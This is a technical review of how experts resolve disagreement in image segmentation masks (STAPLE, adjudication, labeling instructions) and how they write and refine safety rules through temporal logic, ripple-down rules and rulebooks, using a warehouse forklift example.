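An underwater experiment shows vague definitions and poor visibility affecting the same task. In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026) had 104 volunteers outline objects such as rocks and mugs in images taken in real water at three levels of cloudiness. The reference masks came from clear images of the same scenes, so they included objects that were hard to see in the cloudy ones.

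Even in the clearest water, the volunteers disagreed about whether the hole in a mug's handle was part of the mug, and about which things counted as objects. Of the 79 people who saw a clear image, 12 outlined the baseboard under the scene, and two others outlined only the plastic sea creatures. The instructions deliberately left such questions open. In cloudy water, people also missed objects or mistook the bright spots on one rock for several objects.

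Volunteers who began with clear images and moved on to cloudier ones did better in cloudy water than those who started there, and they agreed with each other more. They were also less confident, averaging around 0.3 on the cloudiest images, compared with about 0.55 for the volunteers who started with them. A warehouse could likewise show annotators a well-lit view of an aisle before they label it in the dark. It shouldn't settle a dispute by asking who is most confident, because confidence in the cloudiest images was unrelated to the accuracy of the outlines.

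### Majority vote and STAPLE

Once a team has removed slips and settled the definition, it may still have several slightly different masks. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, in which each pixel gets the label that most experts gave it. This treats all experts as equally reliable.

STAPLE, short for Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation, instead estimates how reliable each expert is. It uses two measures. Sensitivity is the share of the object's true pixels that the expert marked, and specificity is the share of the true background that the expert left unmarked. Both depend on the true mask, which nobody has. As *Quantification of LV function and mass by cardiovascular magnetic resonance* explains, STAPLE gets round this by alternating between two steps:

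1. Use the current sensitivities and specificities to calculate the probability that each pixel belongs to the object.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate each expert's sensitivity and specificity. A pixel with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an object pixel and 0.3 of a background pixel.

The software repeats these steps until the values stop changing. The probability for a pixel is

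W = f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·b)

Here f is the share of pixels expected to belong to the object. The value a is the probability of the experts' marks if the pixel belongs to the object. It is the product of the sensitivity of each expert who marked the pixel and one minus the sensitivity of each who didn't. The value b is the probability of the same marks if the pixel is background. It is the product of the specificity of each expert who didn't mark the pixel and one minus the specificity of each who did. Both products assume that the experts make their errors independently.

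Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each outline a worker in a patch of 200 pixels.

| Who marked the pixels | Number of pixels | Majority vote | STAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40 | Worker | Worker |
| Ana and Ben | 30 | Worker | Worker |
| Ana and Carl | 30 | Worker | Worker |
| Ana only | 5 | Floor | Worker |
| Nobody | 95 | Floor | Floor |

The two methods differ on the five pixels that only Ana marked. Start STAPLE from the majority mask, which has 100 worker pixels and 100 floor pixels, so f is 0.5. Ana marked all 100 worker pixels and 5 of the floor pixels, which gives her a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.95. Ben and Carl each marked 70 worker pixels and no floor, so each has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 1. For the five disputed pixels,

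a = 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

b = 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05

W = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.05) ≈ 0.64

The five pixels now count mostly as worker, which raises Ana's specificity and lowers Ben's and Carl's sensitivity. The probability is 0.85 and then 0.93 in the next two rounds, and it approaches 1. Ben and Carl miss so many pixels that it isn't surprising that they both missed these five, whereas Ana rarely marks pixels that both of them leave out.

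STAPLE uses only the experts' marks, not the image. If the five pixels are the worker's shoe, STAPLE has correctly kept the part of the mask that determines the distance. But if they are a shadow that Ana mistook for a shoe, the table is the same, so STAPLE adds the shadow to the mask.

The result also depends on easily overlooked settings, such as the probability cutoff. If Ana alone had marked 20 pixels and nobody had marked the remaining 80, the probability for her 20 would settle at about 0.62. The mask would include them at a cutoff of 0.5 but not at 0.95. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* built its consensus masks with the 0.95 cutoff, which is the software default.

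STAPLE's result also depends on which pixels are included. *Label Fusion Strategy Selection* ran STAPLE only on pixels that the raters disputed, and reports that this makes it faster and significantly improves its results. In the original example, with f still at 0.5, this restriction would reverse the outcome. Ana marked all 65 disputed pixels, so her mark no longer helps to separate worker from floor there, and the probability for the five pixels stays at about 0.2. A team that uses STAPLE should therefore record its settings and keep the original masks.

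Neither method can correct a mistake that all the experts make. Suppose the worker's other shoe is among the 95 pixels that nobody marked. Majority vote assigns the shoe to the floor. STAPLE does too, giving those pixels zero probability of belonging to the worker, because it has estimated Ana's sensitivity as 1, meaning that she never misses a worker pixel. That estimate is wrong because STAPLE can compare her only with her colleagues, who also missed the shoe.

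Pooling many people's masks had the same limit in the underwater study. In clear water, the combined masks recovered every object in all five scenes. In cloudy water, they recovered many barely visible objects, but none that nearly everyone had missed. The objects they failed to recover were mostly in the upper half of the image, which was further from the camera. In a warehouse, that would be the far end of the aisle.

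Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the share of people who marked a pixel was a much better guide than any one person's confidence. With the best cutoff for that share, the pooled mask was at least as good as the best individual's. But the best cutoff changed with visibility, so one chosen on well-lit frames could erase workers from dark ones.

### Keeping more than one valid mask

Combining masks makes little sense when experts have used different definitions of the object. If two experts include the forks and three leave them out, a majority vote removes the forks, but the result only reflects which definition was more common among those five people. Until someone decides which definition to use, it is better to keep both versions of the mask and label each with its definition.

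Carion and colleagues do something similar when they test SAM 3. A phrase such as "large" or "mouse" can have several reasonable readings, so in the most carefully labelled part of the benchmark, three people independently draw masks for each image and phrase. The researchers compare the model's answer with all three sets of masks and score it on the best match. But difficult phrases for things that aren't in the image have only one label, because there are too many to check three times.

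The human score also depends heavily on which sets of masks are compared. On the items with three sets, it was 76.2 out of 100 when Carion and colleagues compared the two most similar sets for each item, and 55.5 when they compared two chosen at random. The gap came partly from differences in the outlines and the number of objects, and partly from disagreement about whether the object was there at all. Carion and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the task is inherently ambiguous.

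Some of the gap probably comes from slips, though. If one of three people overlooks an object, the other two people's sets are usually the most similar pair, so the score rises even though the phrase has only one sensible reading. Slips also make best-match scoring risky for safety, because a model that misses a worker could get full marks if one annotator missed the same worker. A site could use this scoring for the forks, but only after correcting the slips.

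Conflicting readings also cause trouble in training. If half the training masks for a phrase follow one reading and half follow the other, the model learns to output both with about 50% confidence, often as overlapping masks. Carion and colleagues therefore added an ambiguity module with two parallel branches. For each training example, only the branch with the smaller error learns from it:

loss = min(L₁, L₂)

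Here L₁ and L₂ are the errors of the two branches. A branch that starts out slightly better at one reading receives more training on it, so the two branches gradually specialise. A separate classifier predicts which branch is more likely to be right for a new image. Two branches worked best, and more than three were difficult to train.

The module reduced overlapping instances by 15%, so most of the overlaps remained. Carion and colleagues identified these by dividing the shared area of two masks by the area of the smaller one, which detects a mask inside another better than IoU does. The classifier chooses the reading that seems most likely from the training data, which may not be the one a particular site needs. A warehouse that wants to include the forks should say so.

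### Adjudication step by step

Some disagreements need people to look again. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict procedure for this. Its dataset has 1,709 dashcam clips of rare and mostly dangerous events, such as a car driving against the traffic. Each clip needs a reference description, so the procedure settles disagreements about captions instead of masks, but it would work for either.

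1. OpenAI's o3 model drafts a description from three frames and the name of the event.
2. An annotator compares the draft with all the frames and corrects it.
3. Three evaluators separately judge whether the corrected description is accurate and adequate.
4. If all three approve, the description becomes the reference.
5. If anyone objects, it goes back to the annotator for revision and then to the evaluators again.

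Requiring unanimity prevents two evaluators from outvoting a third who has noticed something. Suppose each evaluator catches a given error 70% of the time. If they work independently, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), whereas a majority vote would let it through 21.6% of the time. Unanimity also creates extra work, because if each evaluator wrongly objects to 10% of good descriptions, 27% of the good ones go back for revision. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often their evaluators disagreed, so the actual amount of extra work is unknown. The benefit is also likely to be smaller than calculated here, because all three evaluators read the same description and may share its mistakes.

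The procedure has no way to end with "we can't tell". Manalu and colleagues didn't need one because they chose only clips in which the event was clearly identifiable. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a warehouse can't leave out its dark frames, so it would need to add that outcome. After two rounds, for example, the experts could label a disputed frame "unknown" or send it to whoever is responsible for the definitions.

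The evaluators don't have to talk to each other in this procedure. Discussion is the obvious alternative, and *FactPICO* (2024) measured its effect, though for text instead of images. Evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical evidence, and pairs of them often disagreed. Clearer instructions improved agreement overall, but not enough on some questions, such as which patients a summary described. The evaluators then discussed the documents they had disagreed on most, agreed on how to rate them, and independently re-rated their earlier documents.

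The evaluators also rated 15 new documents that they hadn't discussed. Agreement on these was significantly higher than on all 75 documents together, which suggests that the discussion had changed how the evaluators understood the questions, rather than only leading them to give way on particular documents. However, the new documents may have been easier, and higher agreement doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate.

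Discussion can have a similar effect on visual judgements. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes a project in which people rated streets individually and then in small groups. In several cases, discussion led them to reinterpret a criterion, notice different visual cues or revise an earlier rating. The groups didn't have to reach a consensus. The project records their reasons and any remaining disagreement, and uses both to decide whether a criterion is suitable for testing models, contested, or impossible to judge from that kind of material.

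*Judgment Sieve* (2023), which tests separate remedies for ambiguity and disagreement, notes that the success of discussion can depend on whether participants know how to argue effectively and are compatible. A confident supervisor could easily talk two annotators out of a correct observation. Having everyone record a judgement separately before and after the discussion would at least show who changed their mind.

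Adjudicators can be wrong too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) points out that people often treat adjudication as final and do it only once. In its own data on errors in medical chatbot answers, some cases went to two adjudicators to see whether they agreed. A warehouse could do the same with a sample of its disputed frames. If two supervisors often settle the same dispute differently, the definition is probably still unclear.

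### Reaching one verdict without hiding the disagreement

A single answer is easier to act on. An alarm either sounds or doesn't, and a safety officer can't act on a log entry of "one third violated". A benchmark is also easier to use with one reference mask per image. But a single mask doesn't show whether three experts agreed or one of them gave in. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that if even the most dedicated annotators disagree, testing a model against one person's mask can give a misleading and somewhat arbitrary result.

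A site can avoid much of this conflict by treating the experts' masks like those of an ensemble and calculating a distance from each. If three masks give 3.4 m, 3.6 m and 3.9 m, the verdict is "complied" each time, so the experts don't need to agree on the outline. If the masks give 2.8 m, 3.3 m and 3.4 m, the disagreement matters because the verdicts differ. A majority vote gives "complied", as does the average distance of about 3.2 m.

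That may be the wrong choice if a missed violation is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose it is ten times as bad, and let p be the probability of a violation. Treating the scene as a violation is then the better choice whenever 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). One expert in three is only a rough estimate of p, but it is well above 9%.

This caution is appropriate for safety decisions, but it would distort a test set. If every disputed scene counted as a violation, a model that measured distances correctly could appear to miss violations. The log should therefore record each expert's mask, the cause of the disagreement and the final verdict separately. Anyone who later changes the definition of a forklift can then find the affected frames and recalculate their verdicts.

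### Better instructions and extra checks

Clearer instructions can prevent some disagreements. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, using images from keyhole bowel surgery. In the study, 156 workers at four annotation companies and 708 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, outlined the surgical instruments. Each worker received one of three sets of instructions. The four companies and Mechanical Turk each labelled the same 234 frames four times with each set, producing 14,040 annotated images in total.

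| Instructions | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 168 words | Baseline |
| Extended text, with uncommon cases | 446 words | No significant improvement |
| Extended text with pictures | 961 words | Odds of a severe error 0.37 times the baseline |

An image had a severe error if at least one instrument had a Dice score of zero, as happens when someone misses it completely. If 20% of images had a severe error with minimal text, multiplying the odds by 0.37 would reduce that to about 8.5%. The pictures did not significantly improve how well people outlined the instruments they had found. Most of the benefit came in difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments.

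The pictures may not explain all of the improvement, because the version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the extended text. The three versions were always tested in the same order, with different annotators for each. The study used only one set of surgical images, and an annotation company that had employed the study's lead author paid for the annotations. Even so, the number of severe errors fell at all five providers when pictures were added.

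A follow-up study, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), examined whether the companies' own quality checks made much difference. Thirty-four quality workers reviewed their colleagues' masks and changed any they considered faulty. The full study covered 57,648 masks from 924 annotators, again of surgical instruments. With the longer instructions, the checks did not change the median Dice score at two of the four companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Most severe errors also remained. Better instructions without any checks improved the masks much more than checks with minimal instructions did.

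The checks were significantly more likely to improve a mask when an instrument was too dark, crossed another or was partly hidden. Rädsch and colleagues therefore suggest finding difficult images and concentrating the checks on those. They tested only the companies' usual process, in which the checker sees the finished mask, so the results don't show how well an independent second mask would work.

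Later work supports both conclusions, with some qualifications. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 experts from companies and research institutes that work on automated driving. It identifies 18 recurring problems, including ambiguous instructions and disagreement between annotators. One interviewee described uncertainty about whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter. Another pointed out that nobody can write explicit guidelines for situations nobody has foreseen, so even good instructions need updating. Several projects had no way to feed such cases back to the annotators, who then repeated the same mistakes.

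*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested a more targeted kind of check in a randomised experiment with 120 participants and 1,800 trials. It compared an ordinary review screen with one that showed where the model was unsure of an object's position. The added cues improved annotation quality and reduced the average time per image by 7.2%, from 26.69 to 24.76 seconds. After adjusting for the quality of the model's initial predictions, the improvement in annotation quality was no longer significant across all images, but it remained for those of medium or high difficulty.

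## How do domain experts write and refine safety rules?

Once experts have agreed whether a forklift's forks belong to its mask, someone has to write the decision as a condition a computer can test. A safety rule usually starts as a sentence in a law or a site manual. Experts make it exact, then change it when the pipeline produces wrong verdicts. The work of making rules exact is best documented in road traffic, and the work of changing them in pathology laboratories.

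### From a traffic law to a formula

Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates this and other rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic. This notation adds a few operators for describing conditions over time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒).

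| Operator | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| G (always) | The condition holds at every moment | The forklift never exceeds 6 km/h |
| F (eventually) | The condition holds at some moment | The forklift parks at some point |
| X (next) | The condition holds at the next time step | The forklift is stationary in the next frame |
| U (until) | One condition holds until another becomes true | The gate stays closed until the forklift has stopped |

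Some versions of temporal logic add time limits. In metric temporal logic, for example, G(alarm ⇒ F[0,5] stopped) means that the forklift stops within five seconds of every alarm.

Esterle and colleagues first split each rule into a premise, which describes when it applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must do. They then collected the exceptions and added "and not this exception" to the premise for each one. Finally, they broke everything down into predicates, which are statements that software can evaluate as true or false at each moment. With the predicates in *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on decision-making in automated vehicles, the safe-distance rule looks like this:

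G(precedes(lead, own) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance(own, lead))

The forklift rule has the same form, and the pipeline tests it for every pair of person and forklift:

G(moving(forklift) ⇒ distance(person, forklift) ≥ 3 m)

A formula like this is either true or false, but a pipeline has to report whether the rule was violated, was followed or did not apply. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a parked forklift satisfies the rule just as a moving one with nobody near it does. The pipeline therefore has to evaluate the premise, A, separately to tell whether the rule applied. The premise also determines which cases violations should be counted against. In the driving data that Esterle and colleagues examined, unsafe lane changes took up almost none of the total time, because a lane change counts for only an instant, but about one lane change in four left too little distance to the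 vehicle behind.

### What counts as a safe distance?

The formula is only as exact as its predicates, and the law does not put a number on "safe". *SanDRA* uses a definition from earlier work on German motorway rules:

d_safe = v·t + v²/(2a) − v_L²/(2a_L)

Here v is the driver's speed, t is the reaction time and a is the maximum braking of the driver's car. The speed and maximum braking of the car in front are v_L and a_L. The first two terms give the distance the driver covers before stopping, and the last gives the distance the car in front covers.

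Suppose both cars travel at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s). If they brake equally well and the rear driver reacts in one second, the safe distance is 27.8 m. If the reaction time stays the same but the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 43.9 m. With equal brakes and a reaction time of half a second, it is 13.9 m. A car following at 35 m therefore breaks the rule only under the second set of assumptions. Esterle and colleagues note that the maximum braking is not clearly defined and can change with the road surface.

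The choice of measure is also open. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a similar stopping distance, but notes that its formulas would also work with time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A situation can be safe by one measure and unsafe by the other. For example, a car 5 m behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision because the gap is not closing, but it could not stop in time if the car in front braked hard.

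In the same formula, the last term is zero for a person standing still. A forklift that brakes at 2 m/s² after a one-second reaction then needs about 1.9 m to stop at walking pace (1.4 m/s) but 5.25 m at 3 m/s. The warehouse's fixed 3 m distance is therefore reasonable only if forklifts drive slowly near people, which is the condition WorkSafe Victoria attaches to it.

Courts have settled some of the vague terms in the traffic rules, holding that merely passing a vehicle counts as overtaking and that a "substantially higher" speed means at least 10 km/h more for trucks. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used the truck figure. They also found no usable definition of dense traffic, so they defined it as at least eight vehicles within 20 m. They replaced the duty to move back to the right "as soon as possible" after overtaking with a weaker rule against moving back before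 the distance is safe. An expert who reviews the resulting formulas needs a list of these choices and who made each one, because the formulas contain only the results.

Even the brackets in a formal rule need checking. Drivers on a dual carriageway may not pass on the right, except in certain lanes, in dense traffic or in built-up areas. The last exception does not apply to motorways. The paper prints the end of this premise as "¬dense ∧ ¬built-up ∨ motorway". By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so this would ban passing on the right on every motorway, even in dense traffic, where the law allows it. Brackets around "¬built-up ∨ motorway" would give the intended reading.

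Running a formula on recordings of normal behaviour can expose such mistakes. In recordings of merging traffic, Esterle and colleagues found that drivers kept too little distance about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. They suggest that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean the formula is wrong, and they found errors in their own predicates this way. The literal forklift rule would fail this test because it counts the driver.

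### Language models write drafts for experts to check

Writing these formulas requires knowing both the field and the notation, so developers increasingly have language models write the first draft. This is now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026).

Early drafts of rules translated by language models needed a lot of correction. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) had models translate 50 traffic rules into formal logic, as drafts for people to edit. GPT-4 translated 72.9% correctly when its instructions included worked examples with the reasoning spelled out, and 43.8% when the examples showed only the answers. The most common mistakes were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong predicates. For example, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", but the "and" has to become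 "or" in the translation because no car is at both at once.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, worked with harder material, 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. They used GPT-4.1, an older model, to translate the rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. The three prompting methods they tested got 15, 12 and 11 rules right. With so few rules, these differences are only weak evidence about which method is better. All three methods failed on a rule that drivers must not begin to overtake if the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line.

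The model often left vague terms undefined, such as a predicate it called "safe_distance". Zin and colleagues count this as a limitation because the software can't run an undefined predicate. For a safety rule, though, a missing definition seems better than an invented number, because it shows an expert exactly where to make a decision.

Recent models make far fewer errors, and a plain-language check removes most of the rest. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) had models translate 500 expert-written requirements into formulas. The requirements covered cars, drones, smart homes and the automated vehicles that carry goods in warehouses. After each attempt, the software translates the formula back into ordinary language. The user either accepts this restatement or explains what is wrong so the model can try again, up to ten attempts in total.

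One requirement was that a projector room's blackout blind must stay closed for the next five minutes. A small model wrote F[0,300] closed, which was restated as the blind being closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objected that it had to stay closed throughout, and the model replaced F with G. Someone who doesn't know formal logic can catch this mistake in the restatement but would be unlikely to notice it in the formula.

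In tests where another language model played the user, the two strongest models produced the right formula about 89% of the time on the first attempt and 99.2% after feedback. Feedback did little for the weakest model, which rose from 6.8% to 7.8%. Experts then audited 634 of the accepted formulas and confirmed 629. The content of the feedback mattered more than the extra attempts. One of the two strongest models reached 89.9% when it was told only that its answer was wrong, and 99.5% when it was also told why. Real users accepted a formula in 92.5% to 100% of their sessions with the four best models.

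However, this check compares the formula with what the user has in mind at the time. Someone who has forgotten about the driver would probably accept "whenever a forklift is moving, every person is at least 3 m away from it". It reads well and matches the sentence they wrote. They are much more likely to think of the driver when an alarm sounds for a forklift with nobody else around. (A vision-language model can also apply rules kept as ordinary text, but such a rule can have the same gap.)

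### Ripple-down rules: one exception for each wrong verdict

Ripple-down rules are the most developed method for letting experts correct rules in this way. Richards (2009) recounts in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that the method grew out of frustration with Garvan ES1, one of the first medical expert systems in routine use. The system added comments to patients' blood test reports to help their doctors interpret them. When its maintainers asked a pathologist for a general rule, the pathologist would give one that seemed right but failed on later cases.

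Compton and Jansen, who developed the method in the late 1980s, concluded that experts justify their conclusions rather than explain how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the case in front of them. The method therefore has experts look at a case with a wrong conclusion and identify what makes it different from an earlier one, without ever having to state a complete rule.

The forklift rule shows how this works. Here, a case is one person and one forklift at one moment, and the expert is the site's safety officer. After the corrections described below, the rules look like this:

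- Rule 0: in every case → not applicable
  - Rule 1: except if the forklift is moving → complied
    - Rule 2: except if the person is within 3 m → violated
      - Rule 3: except if the person is in the cab → complied
        - Rule 4: except if one of the person's feet is outside the cab → violated

The software starts at the top and moves down as long as the conditions hold. The last rule whose condition holds gives the verdict. With each rule, the software also stores the case that led someone to add it, called its cornerstone case. The cornerstone case for rule 2 is a pedestrian standing 2 m from a moving forklift.

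At first, the site has only rules 0 to 2. An alarm then sounds for a driver sitting in a moving forklift with nobody else nearby. The safety officer corrects the verdict to "complied". Rule 2 produced the error, so the software shows the driver's case next to the pedestrian's and lists the differences. The officer chooses "the person is in the cab", and the software adds this as an exception to rule 2. It then retests the stored cases. The pedestrian's verdict is still "violated" because the pedestrian is not in the cab.

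A week later, a driver climbs down before the forklift has fully stopped. Most of the driver's body is still inside the cab, so rule 3 gives "complied", but the officer considers this dangerous. The software compares the case with the cornerstone of rule 3, the seated driver. The officer picks "one foot is outside the cab", which becomes rule 4. A driver who climbs down from a stationary forklift still gets "not applicable", because rule 1 doesn't hold and the software never reaches the exceptions.

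| Case | With rules 0–2 | With rule 3 added | With rule 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 8 m from a moving forklift | Complied | Complied | Complied |
| Pedestrian 2 m from a moving forklift | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Driver seated in a moving forklift | Violated (wrong) | Complied | Complied |
| Driver climbing down while it rolls | Violated | Complied (wrong) | Violated |

The last row shows how an exemption can introduce an error. The original rules gave the right verdict for the driver climbing down, though only by accident, and the exemption for the cab made that verdict wrong. The retest missed the error because nobody had yet stored a case of a driver climbing down.

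*Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) explains that a feature both cases share can't serve as the condition on its own, because it doesn't separate them. Suppose the site treated a whole frame as one case, and the officer chose "there is a driver in the cab" as the exception. That is also true of the frame with the pedestrian 2 m away, so the exception would cancel that violation and nearly every other. The software would prevent this by rejecting the condition.

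In this simple version of the method, comparing the new case with one cornerstone is enough to protect all the stored cases. Each stored case led to its own rule, so the faulty rule's cornerstone is the only stored case that gets its verdict from that rule. Compton and Jansen still had the software recheck every cornerstone after each change. In a perception pipeline, it would make sense to recheck them after every update to the segmentation model too, because a new model may segment the driver's feet differently and so change the verdict even though the rules are the same.

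A site usually has several safety rules, and one case may need a verdict on each. Richards describes a later version of the method that follows every branch whose conditions hold and can return several conclusions. In her animal example, this version used eight rules to give both the species and the broader type, while adding the type to an existing single-conclusion system brought that system to ten rules.

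### Decades of use in pathology laboratories

Garvan ES1's successor, PEIRS, was the first system of ripple-down rules in routine use. Within nine months, it had more than 950 rules for interpreting thyroid tests, blood gases and other results. A staff pathologist without programming skills maintained it alongside normal duties. It grew by about five rules per working day, so each rule probably took less than an hour to add.

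*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) examined several years of activity logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells software based on the method. Experts kept adding rules for years, and could do so very quickly however large or old the collection was. This is encouraging because large rule collections usually become harder to change as they grow. However, the logs don't measure how often the resulting comments were right.

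It's also uncertain how well the experience carries over to images. A blood test gives the expert a number whose meaning is clear. The pipeline computes a scene fact such as "one foot is outside the cab" from a mask, which may be missing the foot. A safety officer who sees a wrong verdict therefore has to check the mask first. If the mask is wrong, adding an exception would build the segmentation error into the rule.

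### Which rule wins when two conflict?

An exception settles a conflict within one rule, but separate rules can also conflict. German law gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way, but it also requires drivers to let others in, one at a time, where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues point out that the regulations never make the second rule an exception to the first. Zin and colleagues found that the language model GPT-4.1 captured many "unless" clauses but didn't consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

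In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues propose ranking the rules openly in a rulebook. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. The ranking is a pre-order, so it doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. One rule can have priority over another, or the two can be equivalent or incomparable (*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, 2021). nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, used rulebooks on its vehicles.

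The order of the rules then determines the order of the outcomes. One outcome is better than another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-priority rule. Suppose an automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. It can pass with 1 m of clearance instead of the required 1.5 m, cross the line to leave more room, or wait.

| Order of priority | Best choice |
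|---|---|
| Clearance, then the line, then making progress | Wait |
| Clearance, then making progress, then the line | Cross the line |
| Clearance first, the other two incomparable | Wait or cross; the rulebook doesn't decide |

Leaving two rules incomparable is honest when nobody has the authority to rank them, but the car still has to choose an action. Strict priority can also give odd results. If clearance ranks above staying in the lane, falling 1 cm short of the required clearance counts as worse than driving 2 m over the line, because any violation of a higher rule outweighs every violation of a lower one. Experts can allow for this by adding a tolerance to the higher rule.

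Censi and colleagues list law, ethics and local culture among the sources of a car's objectives, so engineers shouldn't set the order of the rules alone. Esterle and colleagues also want legal experts to verify their analysis. In a warehouse, it seems sensible for the safety officer to set the order within the limits of the law, and for the engineers to show which recorded scenes each order would affect. The order should determine the response to a violation, but not whether the violation is recorded. If a first aider runs past a moving forklift to reach an injured worker, the log should still record a violation of the distance rule and the reason it was justified.

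### Rules that repair masks

Experts can also write rules about the masks themselves. In *Expert-driven Rule-based Refinement of Semantic Segmentation Maps for Autonomous Vehicles*, Manibardo, Lana and colleagues (2023) started with a road segmentation model that was trained without human labels and produced poor masks. They wrote guidelines for improving its output and report that the masks got better. They wanted to produce rough masks for local roads without paying people to annotate them, so these rules replace some of the correction work rather than check it.

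The Lamarr Institute's *Plants don't walk on the street* describes a version that uses probabilistic soft logic, which lets rules be partly true by giving each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. One rule is that an object standing on a pedestrian path and near traffic lights is a pedestrian. If "on the path" has a value of 0.9 and "near the lights" 0.8, their combined value is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the segmentation model rates "pedestrian" at only 0.4, that is 0.3 below what the rule requires. The software then looks for values that reduce such shortfalls while staying close to the model's output. It learns each rule's weight from annotated images.

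In initial experiments on distorted images, the rules made the segmentation more robust. But the team took the object outlines from the reference masks, so the rules only labeled objects that the software had already found and could not have recovered a pedestrian the model had missed. The institute notes that experts need several rounds to get more specific rules right.

A repair rule based on what is normal can erase the hazards a safety system should find. Workers normally stand on the floor, so a rule might relabel a person standing on a forklift's raised forks as part of the load. The pipeline would then fail to report a person in serious danger. Rules that change masks should therefore correct only what is physically impossible, such as a person 5 m tall, and send unusual results to a human reviewer.

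### Rules that test a detector

A rule can flag a scene that doesn't make sense, instead of changing a mask. *Context-Awareness and Interpretability of Rare Occurrences for Discovery and Formalization* (Polavaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents CAIRO, a system that uses such rules to test detectors for automated driving. Several models find and segment the objects in an image, and CAIRO turns the results into a knowledge graph, a network of objects and the relations between them. Experts write rules that search the graph for signs of failure, such as a wheel without a vehicle, or a pushchair that is near the road in one frame and missing in the next.

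In one test, the team placed a small picture of a stop sign on a large vehicle, which made a widely used detector miss the vehicle. Other models in the system still found both objects, so a rule about traffic signs attached to vehicles flagged the scene. To study the cause, the team varied the sign's size. The detector found the vehicle when the sign covered at most 5% of it or between 30% and 60%, but missed it at other sizes.

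In another test, the team replaced the background of a photo of a car, and the detector labelled the car a person with 99% confidence. The rules still flagged the same two oddities as before, a missing licence plate and wheels of the wrong proportions. This suggests that the rules can keep working when a detector is wrong with high confidence, a failure that uncertainty scores often don't reveal.

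These are demonstrations, as Polavaram and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't measure how many failures the rules find or how many false alarms they raise. The system is also far too slow for live use, averaging 865 seconds of reasoning per frame. Simpler rules over masks can be much faster. De Gasperis and colleagues report about 10 ms per query for their robot's 14 constraints. When they fed the results into the robot's route planner, minimum clearance rose from 4.2 to 4.8 pixels, but the share of violations stayed at 11.8%.

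CAIRO also has to define what a missing fact means. Under an open-world assumption, a fact that isn't in the graph is unknown, and under a closed-world assumption it is false. A search for cars without licence plates needs the closed-world assumption, because the graph doesn't record absences. But under the same assumption, an aisle is treated as empty if the model fails to detect the worker in it. CAIRO combines the two assumptions, so experts can treat a missing fact as false only where a rule requires it.

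A warehouse could use this kind of rule to find people the model has missed. An ordinary forklift can't drive without a driver, so if a moving forklift appears to have an empty cab, the model has probably missed someone. Likewise, if a worker appears in the frames before and after but not in the one between, the model has probably missed them in that frame. Both rules take little compute, and they target misses where the model is confident that no one is there. They would not find a pedestrian whom the model misses in every frame.

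### Can experts trust rules built from exceptions?

Exceptions may pile up until nobody understands the rules. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes a system with exceptions five levels deep. The usual reply is that the expert only needs to understand the rule that fired and its cornerstone case. The pathology logs support this, since adding a rule remained quick in large collections. Richards adds that the software can explain any verdict by listing the conditions along its path.

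This helps the person who adds the next exception more than an inspector who wants to know the site's rule. In its pure form, the method never changes or deletes a rule, so old exceptions remain even when a simpler rule would cover them. If the driver, a trainee and an instructor each have their own exception, the site needs the concept of an authorised occupant. The site could periodically rewrite the rules and run every stored case through the new version. A rewrite that gives the right verdict on every case may still be wrong, but the stored cases make it much safer than starting afresh.

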